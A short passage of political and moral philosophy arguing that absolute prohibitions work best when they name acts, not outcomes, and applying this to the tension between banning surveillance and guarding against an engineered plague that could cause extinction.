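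Some absolute rules largely avoid the problem of risk. An interrogator nearly always knows whether he is torturing someone, so he can tell whether he is obeying a rule against torturing anybody, guilty or innocent. It is harder to be sure of obeying a rule against punishing the innocent, because officials can't be certain who is innocent. Likewise, officials can easily tell whether they are obeying a ban on government cameras in bedrooms, but not whether they are obeying a ban on watching innocent people. An absolute prohibition therefore works best if it names an act and has no exceptions that depend on guilt or on what will happen later.

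A guarantee against extinction cannot be an absolute ban on an act, because extinction is a result. A ban on releasing a plague could be absolute without conflicting with an absolute ban on cameras in bedrooms. But a society with both bans would have to accept that somebody might make a plague in a bedroom. It could lower that risk by tracking ingredients, screening DNA orders and stockpiling vaccines, and judges could assess whether each measure was proportionate. If these measures were not enough, the society would have to live with the remaining danger or break its ban on cameras.
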